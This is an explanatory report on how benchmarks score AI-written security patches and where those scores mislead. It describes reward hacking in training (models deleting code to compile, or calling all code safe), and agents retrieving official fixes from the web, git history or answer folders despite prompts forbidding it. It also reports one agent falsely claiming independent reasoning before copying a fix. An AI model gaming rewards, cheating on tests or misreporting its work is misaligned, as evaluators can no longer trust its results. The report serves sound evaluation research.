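1Password has published feedback from Anthropic, whose model was one of the two in the 1Password study. Anthropic recommends checking patches by running code instead of only inspecting it, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers for now.

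### How often human fixes are incomplete

Ottenheimer objects that the 1Password study has no baseline for how well experienced developers would fix the same flaws. A success rate of 26% would be close to theirs if they got 30%, but far below it if they got 90%. The paper does describe two human fixes that reviewers could check, and both were defective. One was the first kernel fix for Copy Fail. The other came from the maintainers of the web server freenginx, who wrote their own fix instead of using a patch from Trail of Bits and introduced a crash that a client could trigger. Two cases are too few to estimate a human success rate, and both attracted attention because something had gone wrong.

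In a larger sample, attacks by Iranmanesh and colleagues got past the official fixes for 40 of 101 vulnerabilities, though maintainers might not consider every gap part of the original flaw.

A third source is the public record of fixes that failed. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Oren Yomtov of Terra Security searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for fixes that a later advisory called incomplete or open to bypass. The share of such fixes was low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026 among open-source fixes on GitHub.

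In March 2026, the developers of the webmail program Roundcube blocked links to private network addresses but missed other ways of writing the same addresses. They needed three more security fixes, in May, July and August, to close the gaps.

This search can't give a human baseline for 2026, because AI may have written some of that year's fixes. The rise could also be due to more people and models looking for bypasses. Yomtov found that fixes for flaws already under attack were later reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors, and thinks this is probably because more people study them. By the same reasoning, many incomplete fixes in little-studied software are probably never reported.

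A proper comparison would give developers and agents the same flaws and the same information, then have reviewers grade the patches without knowing who wrote them. Wang and colleagues came close, using blind raters who could consult the developers' fixes, but the raters graded only the two agents' patches.

### Whether maintainers accept AI patches

Maintainers decide whether a patch enters a project, so their decisions are another form of expert review. There are still few first-hand figures on security patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 reported issues submitted across 19 projects in the first week, but gives no acceptance rate. Dozens of the company's engineers worked alongside the models, so even a high acceptance rate would not show what the models can do alone.

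For ordinary software tasks, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that maintainers would not merge many AI-written changes that pass the tests in the SWE-bench benchmark. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise after feedback, and that better prompting could probably solve many of the problems with code quality and project conventions. A maintainer may also reject a secure, working patch for its style, so a rejection is weaker evidence of a bad repair than an expert's finding that the flaw remains.

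## Combining the checks into one score

A patch often passes some checks and fails others, but ranking models requires one score per model. There are three common ways to compute it. A gate counts a patch only if it passes every check. A weighted sum gives a patch partial credit for each check it passes. A gated sum gives no credit unless the patch meets one condition, such as blocking the exploit, and then adds up the results of the other checks.

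### The joint pass rate

A gate's score over many patches is the joint pass rate, the share of patches that pass everything. Some papers give only the pass rate for each check, and readers can't work out the joint rate from those. Suppose a share *a* of patches pass the security checks and a share *b* pass the functional ones. The joint rate can't be higher than the smaller of the two. It is lowest when the failures overlap as little as possible. Then 1 − *a* of the patches fail on security, a different 1 − *b* fail on function, and *a* + *b* − 1 are left. So

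max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ joint pass rate ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

On PatchBench, the top agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) passed the security checks on 81.7% of tasks and the behaviour checks on 70.9%. Given those two rates, the share of patches that passed both could be anywhere from 52.6% to 70.9%, and Shen and colleagues measured 59.2%. That means 126 of the 213 patches passed both kinds of check, 48 passed only the security checks, 25 passed only the behaviour checks, and 14 failed both.

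Multiplying the two rates gives 57.9%, which happens to be close. But multiplication assumes that passing one check doesn't affect the chance of passing the other, which is often false. In Al-Maamari's Java study, 25.1% of the patches blocked the exploit and 35.1% passed every functional test. Multiplying those rates gives 8.8%, but 24.8% of the patches did both, because all but one of the patches that blocked the exploit also passed the functional tests.

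Averaging the two rates can reverse a ranking. With the OpenHands software on PatchBench, GPT-5 averages 63.4% over security and behaviour and Gemini 3.5 Flash averages 62.9%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash solved slightly more tasks because the same patch passed both kinds of check more often.

The uncertainty grows with the number of checks. If each of five checks has a 90% pass rate, anywhere from 50% to 90% of patches could pass all five.

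### The Security Repair Score

Al-Maamari also proposes a weighted sum, the Security Repair Score:

SRS = *C* × (0.5 · *S* + 0.5 · *F*)

*C* is 1 if the patch compiles and 0 otherwise. *F* is the number of tests the patched program passes, divided by the number that the developers' version passes. *S* combines the exploit with the scanner Semgrep:

*S* = *P* × (1 − min(*W*<sub>after</sub> / max(*W*<sub>before</sub>, 1), 1))

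*P* is 1 if the patch blocks the exploit and 0 otherwise, and the two *W* terms count Semgrep's warnings before and after the patch.

The table applies this score to the five patches for the invented function. The functional tests send messages of 5, 40 and 64 bytes. In one column the scanner reports nothing, and in the next it warns about the `memcpy` line whenever that line is present. For comparison, the gate requires a patch to pass those three tests and block all four attacks from the first section. The gated sum is 0 if any attack succeeds, and 0.5 plus half the share of functional tests passed if all four fail.

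| Patch | Gate | SRS, scanner silent | SRS, scanner warns about `memcpy` | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no change | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B: body deleted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C: rejects only 300 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D: rejects above 64 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| E: rejects 64 and above | 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

A scanner that recognises risky calls but overlooks the new length check would keep warning about `memcpy` after the correct repair. In that case, leaving the code unchanged scores as well as the correct repair and better than patch E, which fixes the vulnerability but drops one legitimate kind of message. If the scanner gives no warning, the ranking is more sensible, but patch C still gets full marks because *P* depends only on the known exploit.

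The gate picks out D, but it gives E the same zero as A, although E is one character away from being right. A model that progressed from writing patches like A to patches like E would show no improvement. The gated sum would reflect that progress, but it also gives 0.50 for deleting the function, so it has a loophole too.

In the study, the scanner term seems to have made no difference. The mean of *S* was 0.251, which equals the share of patches that blocked the exploit (80 out of 319). The mean of *F* was 0.832 and the mean SRS was 0.542.

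A program that returned every vulnerable file unchanged would have scored about 0.5, since unchanged code compiles and passes nearly all its tests. A model could therefore get almost all of the 0.542 without attempting a repair, so the score does not mean that the model got about half of the task right.

The score also misorders the types of weakness:

| Weakness type | Patches that passed everything | Mean SRS |
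|---|---|---|
| Permissions (CWE-264) | 15% | 0.573 |
| XML external entities (CWE-611) | 40% | 0.516 |
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 0% | 0.469 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 20% | 0.458 |

The model gets a higher combined score on input validation, where it fixed none of the vulnerabilities, than on path traversal, where it fixed a fifth. This is because its input-validation patches compiled more often.

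Al-Maamari also concludes from these scores that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help, since only one patch scored between 0.8 and 1. The formula makes such a gap almost inevitable. Because *P* is either 0 or 1, a patch that leaves the exploit working can't score above about 0.5, however close it came to the right idea.

### A penalty for abstaining

VulnRepairEval, the benchmark of 23 Python vulnerabilities, ranks models with a more elaborate formula. Wang and colleagues start from three rates: *P*<sub>succ</sub>, the share of vulnerabilities repaired; *P*<sub>corr</sub>, the share of patches that apply cleanly to the source code; and *V*<sub>dnf</sub>, the share of cases in which the model declared the code safe or offered no patch. The score is

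*S*<sub>p</sub> = [5 · *L* · *P*<sub>succ</sub> / (4 · *L* + *P*<sub>succ</sub>)] × (1 − 0.5 · *V*<sub>dnf</sub>), where *L* = ln(1 + *P*<sub>corr</sub>).

The part in square brackets resembles F1 but gives repair more weight than formatting. The logarithm makes each further gain in formatting count less, and the last factor can halve the score of a model that always abstains.

| Model | Repaired | Applied cleanly | Abstained | *S*<sub>p</sub> |
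|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.152 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0.104 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 0.052 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.000 |

Wang and colleagues say the score is only for breaking ties on the leaderboard, and they base their findings on *P*<sub>succ</sub>. But the score also changes the order of models that aren't tied. DeepSeek V3 repaired three vulnerabilities and ranks below Gemini 2.0 Flash, which repaired two. GPT-3.5 Turbo gets no credit for its one successful repair because the harness had to tolerate small errors in the patch's format, which made *P*<sub>corr</sub> zero. Sorting by *P*<sub>succ</sub> first and using *S*<sub>p</sub> only to break ties would avoid both results.

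The penalty also counts the same failure more than once, because a model that abstains already gets no credit for a repair or for a patch that applies cleanly. Abstaining is always a mistake in this benchmark, since every program is vulnerable. For a maintainer who has to read what the model submits, though, a wrong patch can easily take more time than no patch, yet *S*<sub>p</sub> ranks the wrong patch higher.

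### Sums without any tests

Some scores contain no evidence from running the program. Zibaeirad (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, collects patches from ten open models for flaws in the Linux kernel and keeps the one with the highest value of

*S* = 0.2 · ROUGE + 0.2 · CodeBLEU + 0.3 · Complexity + 0.3 · Length.

ROUGE and CodeBLEU measure resemblance to the developers' fix, complexity counts the independent paths through the code, and the formula includes length because longer code often goes with more thorough fixes. None of them tests whether the flaw is gone. ROUGE and CodeBLEU also require the developers' fix, so nobody could use the formula to choose a patch for a flaw the developers haven't fixed yet.

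The problem appears in one of the paper's own examples, a patch that Llama 3 8B wrote for CVE-2016-1237, which let users bypass permission checks on a file server. The patch had a sound structure and moderate complexity, but it left out both the permission check and the locking that the real fix added. Llama 3 8B was still among the models whose patches did best under this score.

Similarity terms can also lower the scores of good patches. *AgenticRepair* (2026) describes a repair agent that succeeded on 220 of the 300 tasks in the full SEC-bench dataset. None of its 298 patches was identical to the reference patch, and their average content similarity was about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similarity term in SEC-bench's score would have lowered the scores of nearly all 220 successes.

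### Weighting the cases instead of the checks

A benchmark can judge each patch strictly and still use weights when it averages over tasks. SecCodeBench-V2, from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, does this with 98 flaws taken from Alibaba's own software. The model writes a function from a description in some settings and repairs a flawed one in others. As Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, the benchmark runs the functional tests first and gives the model up to three chances to correct failures. Only code that works goes on to the security tests, so code that doesn't work gets no credit for being secure.

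Each attempt scores 1 or 0, and the score for a case is the average of ten attempts. The cases are then combined by severity:

Score = Σ (pass rate of case × severity weight) / Σ severity weights

The weights are 4 for critical flaws, 2 for high-severity flaws and 1 for medium-severity flaws. The overall score is another weighted average, in which tasks without a security hint count four times as much as tasks with one.

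The benchmark has 34 critical cases, 49 high and 15 medium. With these weights, the critical ones are 35% of the cases but 55% of the score. A model that solved only the critical cases would score 0.55, while one that solved all the others would score 0.45 despite solving nearly twice as many. A company may want this when critical flaws let attackers run their own code. But the score is no longer the share of tasks solved, and Chen and colleagues sensibly publish an unweighted version too.

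### The case for partial credit

Al-Maamari argues that a plausible but imperfect patch deserves partial credit because it can serve as a temporary mitigation. Patch C would help for a few hours if attackers were known to be sending exactly 300 bytes. A graded score also lets developers of repair tools compare attempts when nearly all of them fail the gate.

However, attackers can use a published patch to work out where to look for any route it leaves open. Partial credit for functionality is even harder to defend, because the vulnerable program already functions. A sensible baseline for any weighted sum would be the unchanged program's score, so that a patch earns credit only for what it adds. None of the three patch scores above subtracts this baseline.

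A study can resolve much of the dispute by publishing how many patches pass both the security and functionality checks, only security, only functionality, and neither. Readers can then calculate the gate or any weighted sum of the two results. They can't recover the four counts from a mean score, since a mean SRS of 0.5 could come from a model that leaves all the code unchanged or from one that repairs half the flaws perfectly and writes code that doesn't compile for the rest.

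### When a score becomes a training reward

Developers also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that fixed weighted sums are common. They advise against sums in which a good score on a proxy, such as similarity to a reference, can make up for a failed test.

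A false acceptance does more damage in training than in evaluation. Suppose that in every 100 attempts, a model writes 30 patches like C, which special-case the exploit, and 5 like D, which repair the flaw. If the reward requires only that the known exploit fail and the older tests pass, both kinds earn the full reward. Training then reinforces special-casing six times as often as repair, and the reward rises even though most of the newly rewarded patches are symptom patches.

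This example is hypothetical, but Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CCrepairBench*, measured the same effect on a simpler task, repairing C++ code that does not compile. Their reward is a gated sum. An LLM judge first decides whether a repair is a "genuine fix" or something else, such as a deletion of the offending code. A genuine fix earns 0.5, and another 0.5 if it compiles. Anything else earns nothing. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward and, for comparison, on compilation alone:

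| Training | Compiled | Judged a genuine fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Imitating correct repairs | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Reward for compiling only | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Gated reward | 81.9% | 70.8% |

When trained with the compile-only reward, the model learned to delete code, and deletions accounted for 96% of its successful compilations. Nepal and colleagues saw a few such deletions when they only showed a model its compiler errors.

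The 70.8% should be treated with some caution because the same kind of judge gave out the rewards and graded the results, so part of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. The judge agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with one another (F1 of 0.602 against 0.592), but that is far from perfect agreement. Neither problem could explain a fall from 49.9% to 0.9%.

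A model trained to detect vulnerabilities can earn easy reward by calling all code safe. In *VULPO*, a study by the group behind *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen3-4B for naming the correct CWE type on vulnerable code and for calling fixed code safe. Half of the samples were fixed versions, and calling one safe is much easier than naming a CWE type, so the model soon answered "safe" every time. Rewarding only the yes-or-no verdict did not cause this collapse, but it left the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning.

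Their own reward grades the reasoning as well:

*R* = 0.4 · *r*<sub>verdict</sub> + [0.2 · *r*<sub>location</sub> + 0.4 · *r*<sub>reasoning</sub>, only if the verdict is right] + *r*<sub>format</sub>

The verdict, which must concern the documented flaw, scores +1 or −1. Location and reasoning each score 0, 0.5 or 1, and a badly formatted answer loses 0.2. In a well-formatted answer, a wrong verdict gets a total of −0.4, a right verdict with worthless reasoning gets 0.4, and a fully correct answer gets 1. Li and colleagues also multiply the training signal on vulnerable samples so that a model no longer benefits from always answering "safe".

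The trained model got 22.6% of pairs right, up from 7.5% for the original Qwen3-4B and 15.0% after supervised training alone. Performance dropped when Li and colleagues removed the reasoning term, and dropped further without the location term. When they had a different judge regrade the final answers, the score was 22.3%, which makes it unlikely that the model had only learned to satisfy the first judge. In about two thirds of pairs, the model still missed the flaw in the vulnerable version and cleared the fixed one.

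SynthFix (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for training repair models, adds up many more signals. It rewards a patch for parsing correctly, resembling the reference in structure, raising few warnings, and passing Semgrep's checks and the public tests. It also rewards edits that look like repairs, such as added bounds checks. Patches C and E would both earn that last reward, because it doesn't depend on whether the check is correct.

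Training on this sum alone did not help. A model trained by imitation solved 45 of 389 ordinary bugs in C programs, and the reward-trained one solved 41. Across five models and three benchmarks, the reward-trained versions scored 1.5 points lower on average. The full system solved 66 of the 389 bugs, mostly because it wrote 16 candidate patches per bug and used the same signals to choose among them. The checks can apparently still be useful for choosing between finished patches, even if training on them works poorly.

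SynthFix's security results are much weaker evidence. They come from 16 functions, and a function counts as repaired when Semgrep no longer reports the flaw. SynthFix also uses Semgrep's output as one of the signals for choosing its patch, so the 97.5% average partly measures how well the system can pass a scan it has already used.

Researchers have measured models learning to delete code that won't compile and to call all code safe. None of these three studies rewarded a model for blocking known exploits and then counted the symptom patches it had learned to write. Such a reward would probably teach special-casing, because the mechanism is the same and a patch like C is often easier to find than the root cause. The similarity-based rewards that Masud and colleagues list in earlier work on vulnerability repair probably have a similar problem. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, an unchanged function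 scored higher on CodeBLEU than any model's output, so a model trained on CodeBLEU might well learn to change as little as possible.

### Where a reasoning score belongs

VULPO's results support grading explanations during training. Whether the grade belongs in a published score depends on the task.

In detection, a verdict without a correct reason is worth little, since a developer can't act on it. Li and colleagues examined 5,527 answers in which DeepSeek-R1 had correctly called code vulnerable. Their breakdown implies that only about 1,900 of these, or 34%, identified the documented root cause. A weighted sum would still give the other roughly 3,600 partial credit. Giving credit only when the cause is correct, as Lu and colleagues do with their triplets, better suits how people use the answer.

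Repair is different because the patch can be tested directly. If a patch removes the flaw and preserves the program's behaviour, a wrong explanation doesn't make the program less secure. A good explanation may help a developer replace a failed patch, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. Adding the patch and explanation scores lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. Under VADER's scheme, which gives the patch 5 of 10 points, a response with a useless patch and full marks for everything else would score 50%, close to the best tested model's 55%.

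Reasoning grades also depend on the judge, so in a combined score a change of judge could look like a change in the model's ability to repair code. For repair, the reasoning grade is therefore more informative when reported beside the joint pass rate than when included in it. A separate grade can also help identify patches that passed the tests even though the model misunderstood the flaw.

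## Memorised fixes, leaked answers and other effects of the test setup

A repair score can rise or fall while the model's skill stays the same. The model may remember the official fix from its training data or find a copy of it during the test. The test harness may also give one agent more information than another or record a good patch as a failure.

### Measuring how closely a patch matches the official fix

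Most benchmarks use old vulnerabilities from public projects, so models have probably seen many of the fixes in training. A model that reproduces a fix from memory can pass every check, but its success is poor evidence of how it would handle a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

Exact match misses many reproduced fixes. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the developers of OpenEXR, an image library, added a bounds check that prints an error message and returns. Codex put the same check in the same place with the same return value, but worded the message differently, added a comment and changed the limit of a loop.

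To catch such cases, they adapted CodeBLEU into a measure called DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 · BLEU(Δ<sub>r</sub>, Δ<sub>c</sub>) + 0.3 · BLEU<sub>weight</sub>(Δ<sub>r</sub>, Δ<sub>c</sub>) + 0.2 · Match<sub>ast</sub>(*C*<sub>r</sub>, *C*<sub>c</sub>) + 0.2 · Match<sub>df</sub>(*C*<sub>r</sub>, *C*<sub>c</sub>)

Δ<sub>r</sub> stands for the lines the developers changed and Δ<sub>c</sub> for the lines the model changed. *C*<sub>r</sub> and *C*<sub>c</sub> are the nearby code related to those lines, such as the conditions that control them and the statements that define their variables. The first two terms ignore comments, treat all literal values (such as numbers and quoted text) as interchangeable, and keep added lines separate from removed ones. DiffBLEU leaves out most of the unchanged code, so a patch can't score highly just by leaving a long function unchanged, as it can on CodeBLEU.

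Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. They chose this threshold using 100 patches by the model Kimi K2.6, which three security researchers had compared with the developers' fixes, and then tested it on 100 more. In the test, every patch above the threshold was substantially similar to the official fix, as were 1.1% of those below it. That 1.1% must be one patch out of about 90, so only about ten patches can have been above the threshold. The security researchers also judged only similarity, and a patch can be similar to the official fix without being memorised.

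The main experiment used the 300 tasks in SEC-bench. In one setting, a model received only the code that the developers had changed, the enclosing function and related definitions. In the other, the same model worked as an agent with the whole repository, the exploit and the sanitizer's report, and it could build and test the code.

| Model | Above 0.75, model alone | Above 0.75, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
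| GPT-5.6 Sol (in Codex) | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (in Claude Code) | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (in OpenHands) | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the repository gives a model more context, which helps it recall the fix.

### What a close match can prove

A short fix may have only one natural form, so a close match to the official fix doesn't show that a model memorised it. Many programmers would repair the invented function with `if (n > 64) return;` without having seen the official fix. A close match doesn't show that a patch is correct either. Since DiffBLEU treats all numbers alike, `if (n > 65) return;` would match the official line perfectly but still let a sender write one byte past the buffer.

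Agents' patches may also have been more similar for other reasons. An agent can look up the names that a project uses. VulMaster, one of the models in Han and colleagues' tests, could not see one such name, a constant, and replaced it with the number 128. An agent can also test and correct its patch, which makes the patch more likely to resemble a correct fix. Some agents may have copied the answer from the project's git history, the record of its past changes. Le and colleagues report that SEC-bench leaves the full history in the workspace, and Shen and colleagues don't mention removing it for this experiment.

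A low similarity score doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. *AgenticRepair* concludes from low textual similarity that its agent wrote new repairs on SEC-bench, but it measured the overlap between the patches' lines. On such a measure, a line with one renamed variable can count as completely different.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) use two checks, neither of which relies on the model's patch, to judge whether a model has probably seen a fix. The first is whether the model can complete unusual snippets from the project word for word, which suggests that it trained on that project. The second is whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. They applied these checks to two benchmarks of ordinary bugs, SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. On medium-difficulty tasks, the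 success rates of the top ten submissions fell by more than a fifth when the tasks that a model had probably seen were excluded. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on memory. However, the excluded tasks may also have been easier for other reasons.

The strongest evidence that a model has memorised a fix is a detail in its patch that it could not have worked out from the code. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, describes a patch for the python-rsa library with a comment citing CVE-2020-13757, an identifier that appeared in neither the task nor the code. In a numpy patch, the model reproduced 34 lines of the official fix exactly, including an idiosyncratic comment.

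### Moving old flaws into newer code

PatchBench makes remembered fixes harder to use. Shen and colleagues reverse the developers' fix to get a change that puts the flaw back. They then search the project's history for the newest version where, with this change applied, the program compiles, the exploit causes the same sanitizer error and the developers' fix stops it.

Next, they rewrite the code around the flaw without changing how the program behaves. Automatic tools rename variables, rewrite loops, swap blocks and operands, insert distracting code, and sometimes move a condition into a new function. The researchers repair any rewrite that breaks the program. The original patch no longer fits, so an agent that has memorised it must at least adapt it.

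On PatchBench, the share of patches scoring above 0.75 was 0.0% for Codex, 1.4% for Claude Code and 0.9% for OpenHands. The rewriting probably doesn't account for the whole drop. PatchBench contains only flaws whose official fix is away from the crash site, and agents often patch the crash site instead. About 40% of their patches scored zero because they changed none of the places that the reference patch changed. An agent could also still remember the idea behind a fix.

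Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol blocked the known exploit in 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of PatchBench tasks. The tasks differ, but the similar rates suggest that it didn't need memorised fixes to pass the exploit check. It seems to score highly more because the check is weak than because it remembers fixes.

### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent doesn't need to remember a fix if it can find one. Le and colleagues describe three cases in which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so:

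- **Web search.** The task was a flaw in xz, a compression package written in Go. The agent's first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the last of them fetched the official fix. Its patch passed both the exploit check and the maintainers' tests.
- **Git history.** The bug description for bluemonday, a Go package that cleans up HTML, mentioned an earlier related issue. The agent searched the history for that issue and found a commit with the same change as the official fix, which it followed almost line for line.
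- **A readable answer folder.** The harness told the agent to look in a folder for build scripts and other task files. The folder also held the official fix for the PHP bug it was working on, and the agent's edits were textually identical to that fix.

Le and colleagues set up the second and third cases to study these leaks, so the cases don't show how often agents use leaked answers in a well-run test. A sensible developer would also search the history for a related bug. The fault lies with the harness, which leaks the answer, so the score no longer measures whether the agent could work out a repair.

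Disabling the web-search tool doesn't stop an agent with a command line from downloading files. Le and colleagues cut off internet access at the network level, replace the repository's commit history with a single commit containing the vulnerable code, and keep the grading files where the agent can't read them.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested searched for the answer even in an environment where the answer could not leak. NIST calls for shared methods of detecting and preventing cheating on agent benchmarks, and warns that more capable models may find new ways to cheat.

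### Endor Labs' audit

Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security software, runs a public ranking of coding agents. Each task involves code that was once part of a security fix, but the agent isn't told this. The prompt forbids searching the git history or the web, or recovering an existing fix in any other way.

Endor Labs flags suspicious solutions using signals such as the agent's log of actions and the solution's similarity to the official fix. A language model then reviews each flagged solution, and confirmed cases lose credit. Some tasks have tests so closely tied to the official fix that an honest patch will almost certainly fail. Endor Labs excludes these tasks from the score but keeps them as traps, because passing one suggests the agent had the answer.

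Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports 182 confirmed cases across the ranking, of which 137 were fixes recalled from training and 6 were copied from the workspace, which leaves 39 from git or the web. The total is uncertain because the counts for individual agents in the same post add up to 202. For Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, removing such cases and correcting grading errors cut the share of secure, working solutions from 23.5% to 14.5%.

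In one workspace case, the agent had to write part of Mako, a tool for generating web pages. It found a fixed copy of Mako among the installed packages and read it. It immediately wrote that the copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", although its log contained no earlier draft. It then copied the code character for character. An agent's own account of its reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it didn't copy.

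The agent software also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.6 had 11 confirmed cases in Claude Code, all involving git or the web, and none in Cursor, another coding tool.

Later counts varied widely between models. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) lists no confirmed cases for GPT-6 Astra, 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 38 for Claude Opus 5. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that 63 of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions were removed because the model had recalled the official fix.

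OpenAI's models look much better than Anthropic's here, but the comparison has weaknesses. Codex restricts the agent to one directory and a list of approved commands, which blocks most leaks but can't prevent the model from recalling memorised fixes. The final decisions depend on a language model's judgement. Endor Labs also has a commercial interest in the subject and a product integration with OpenAI.

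The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex also show how much the definition of memorisation matters. DiffBLEU classed 22% of the model's SEC-bench patches as memorised, while Endor Labs confirmed one case across all its tasks. The tasks are different, but Endor Labs also doesn't count a close match as memorised when it finds signs of independent work, so some of DiffBLEU's 22% may be fixes the model worked out itself.

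### What the agent is told

Le and colleagues measured the effect of extra information by running Claude Sonnet 4.0 on the same bugs with and without it. In one experiment, the prompt included the project's build and test scripts. In the other, it included those scripts and the exploit.

| Bugs | Information added | Exploit blocked | Maintainers' tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C/C++ | Build and test scripts | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
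| 62 in Go | Build and test scripts | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| 25 in Rust | Build and test scripts | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| 62 in Go | Exploit as readable code | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| 25 in C/C++ | Exploit as an input file | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

Most Go and Rust projects build with their language's standard commands, which an agent can guess. C and C++ projects use many different build systems, so the scripts save the agent from working out how to test its patch.

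The format of the exploit mattered just as much. A Go exploit is a short program that shows which function to call and how the call goes wrong. A C exploit is often a file of bytes that look meaningless, and the agent already had a sanitizer report showing where the program crashed.

Pass rates on the maintainers' tests rose far less in percentage points, but the C/C++ figures are too small to prove much. The scripts led to five more blocked exploits and two more passes on the maintainers' tests, which are proportionally similar gains. The Go result is clearer, because the agent blocked 16 more exploits when it could see the exploit but passed the maintainers' tests on only four more bugs. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from stopping the known attack rather than repairing the program as its developers intended.

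Some of these bugs may have been in the model's training data. Le and colleagues argue that this can't explain the differences, because they compared the same model on the same bugs. Their argument is mostly convincing, though a readable exploit could also help a model recognise a bug it has seen before.

### Faults in the harness

Harness faults can make a capable agent fail. Le and colleagues noticed that some Claude Code runs took tens of minutes longer than the project's build and tests could explain. Before each command, Claude Code sent a request to a second, smaller model to check that the command was safe. The researchers' system had no connection to that model, so each request hung for about two minutes before Claude Code ran the command without the check.

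Fifteen such delays would use up the researchers' usual limit of 30 minutes per task. The agent's log showed nothing unusual, and the researchers found the cause only by reading the record of requests to the models. The fault affected large projects most because they need more commands, so it could easily have looked like a weakness on difficult tasks.

How a harness handles timeouts also affects scores. GPT-6 Astra reached Endor Labs' one-hour limit on 29 tasks, but Codex still submitted the changes made so far. Of those 29 patches, 22 passed the functional tests and 12 also passed the security tests. Another harness might have counted all 29 as failures.

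In the Fiber case from the section on maintainers' tests, the harness failed a correct repair because the maintainers' tests conflicted with the agent's edits. The harness adds those tests with a git command that rejects all of the test changes if any conflict. Le and colleagues recommend recording such cases as harness errors instead of failed patches. SWE-bench and Multi-SWE-bench add their tests in the same way. Some other benchmarks run whatever tests are in the workspace when the agent finishes, so an agent could pass by weakening or deleting them.

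Grading errors can also favour the model. Endor Labs used to count failed tests without checking which ones had failed. On a task from the image library Pillow, it allowed up to three failures, so it recorded a pass when two tests failed, even though one of them was the security test.

### What a report should state

Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used in research on AI-written patches. Five were designed for or commonly used with language-model agents, five came from older work on automatic repair, and three were collections of vulnerabilities with no means of running them. None of the five agent benchmarks dealt with all nine problems on the researchers' list. The table lists the survey's findings next to the five items on the researchers' reporting checklist.

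| What to report | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, including any instructions for particular tasks | No benchmark documented the exploit's format or measured the effect of build instructions |
| The agent's tools and network access | No benchmark blocked internet access at the network level |
| The source of the code and what was removed from it | Six kept the full git history |
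| The checks that decide success | Three used only the known exploit |
| An analysis of why attempts failed | Only two documented their time limits |

They also recommend publishing scores with and without optional help such as exploits and build scripts. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, turns the findings into four questions for people choosing a commercial tool: whether the maintainers' tests were run, whether the agent had the internet or the git history, what the prompt said about building and testing, and how timeouts and harness errors were counted.

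Shen and colleagues publish PatchBench's full prompt, spending limit, checks and main types of failure. They report disabling web search and browsing tools, but don't say whether an agent could reach the internet from the command line or read the project's git history.

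## What the scores show about the security of AI-written code

A repair score from a clean test setup shows how well a model fixes flaws that someone has already found. People often treat it as evidence for two broader claims, that the model writes new code without such flaws and that software built with AI is secure. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example with the invented function |
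|---|---|---|
| The model can fix a known flaw | The vulnerable program, attacks on it and tests of normal behaviour | The model receives the faulty `receive` and returns patch D |
| The model writes new code without a given flaw | A task where the flaw could easily occur, then functional tests and attacks on the same program | The model receives only a description of the protocol and writes a `receive` that checks the length |
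| Software built with AI is secure | A search of whole programs for flaws of every kind, including flaws in their design and settings | An auditor examines the entire server, including its login and who may read the messages |

To show that AI made software more or less secure, a study also needs comparable software that people wrote without it.

An agent that can repair vulnerable code won't necessarily write secure code. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol blocked the known exploit in 97% of PatchBench's repair tasks and passed every check in 59%. When asked for new code in a benchmark that never mentions security, the same agent and model wrote code that worked and resisted the attacks in only 24.7% of tasks. The tasks differ, so the gap between these scores is only a rough measure of the difference between repairing and writing code, but the agent wasn't told there was a flaw to avoid when it wrote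 new code.

### Tests of newly written code

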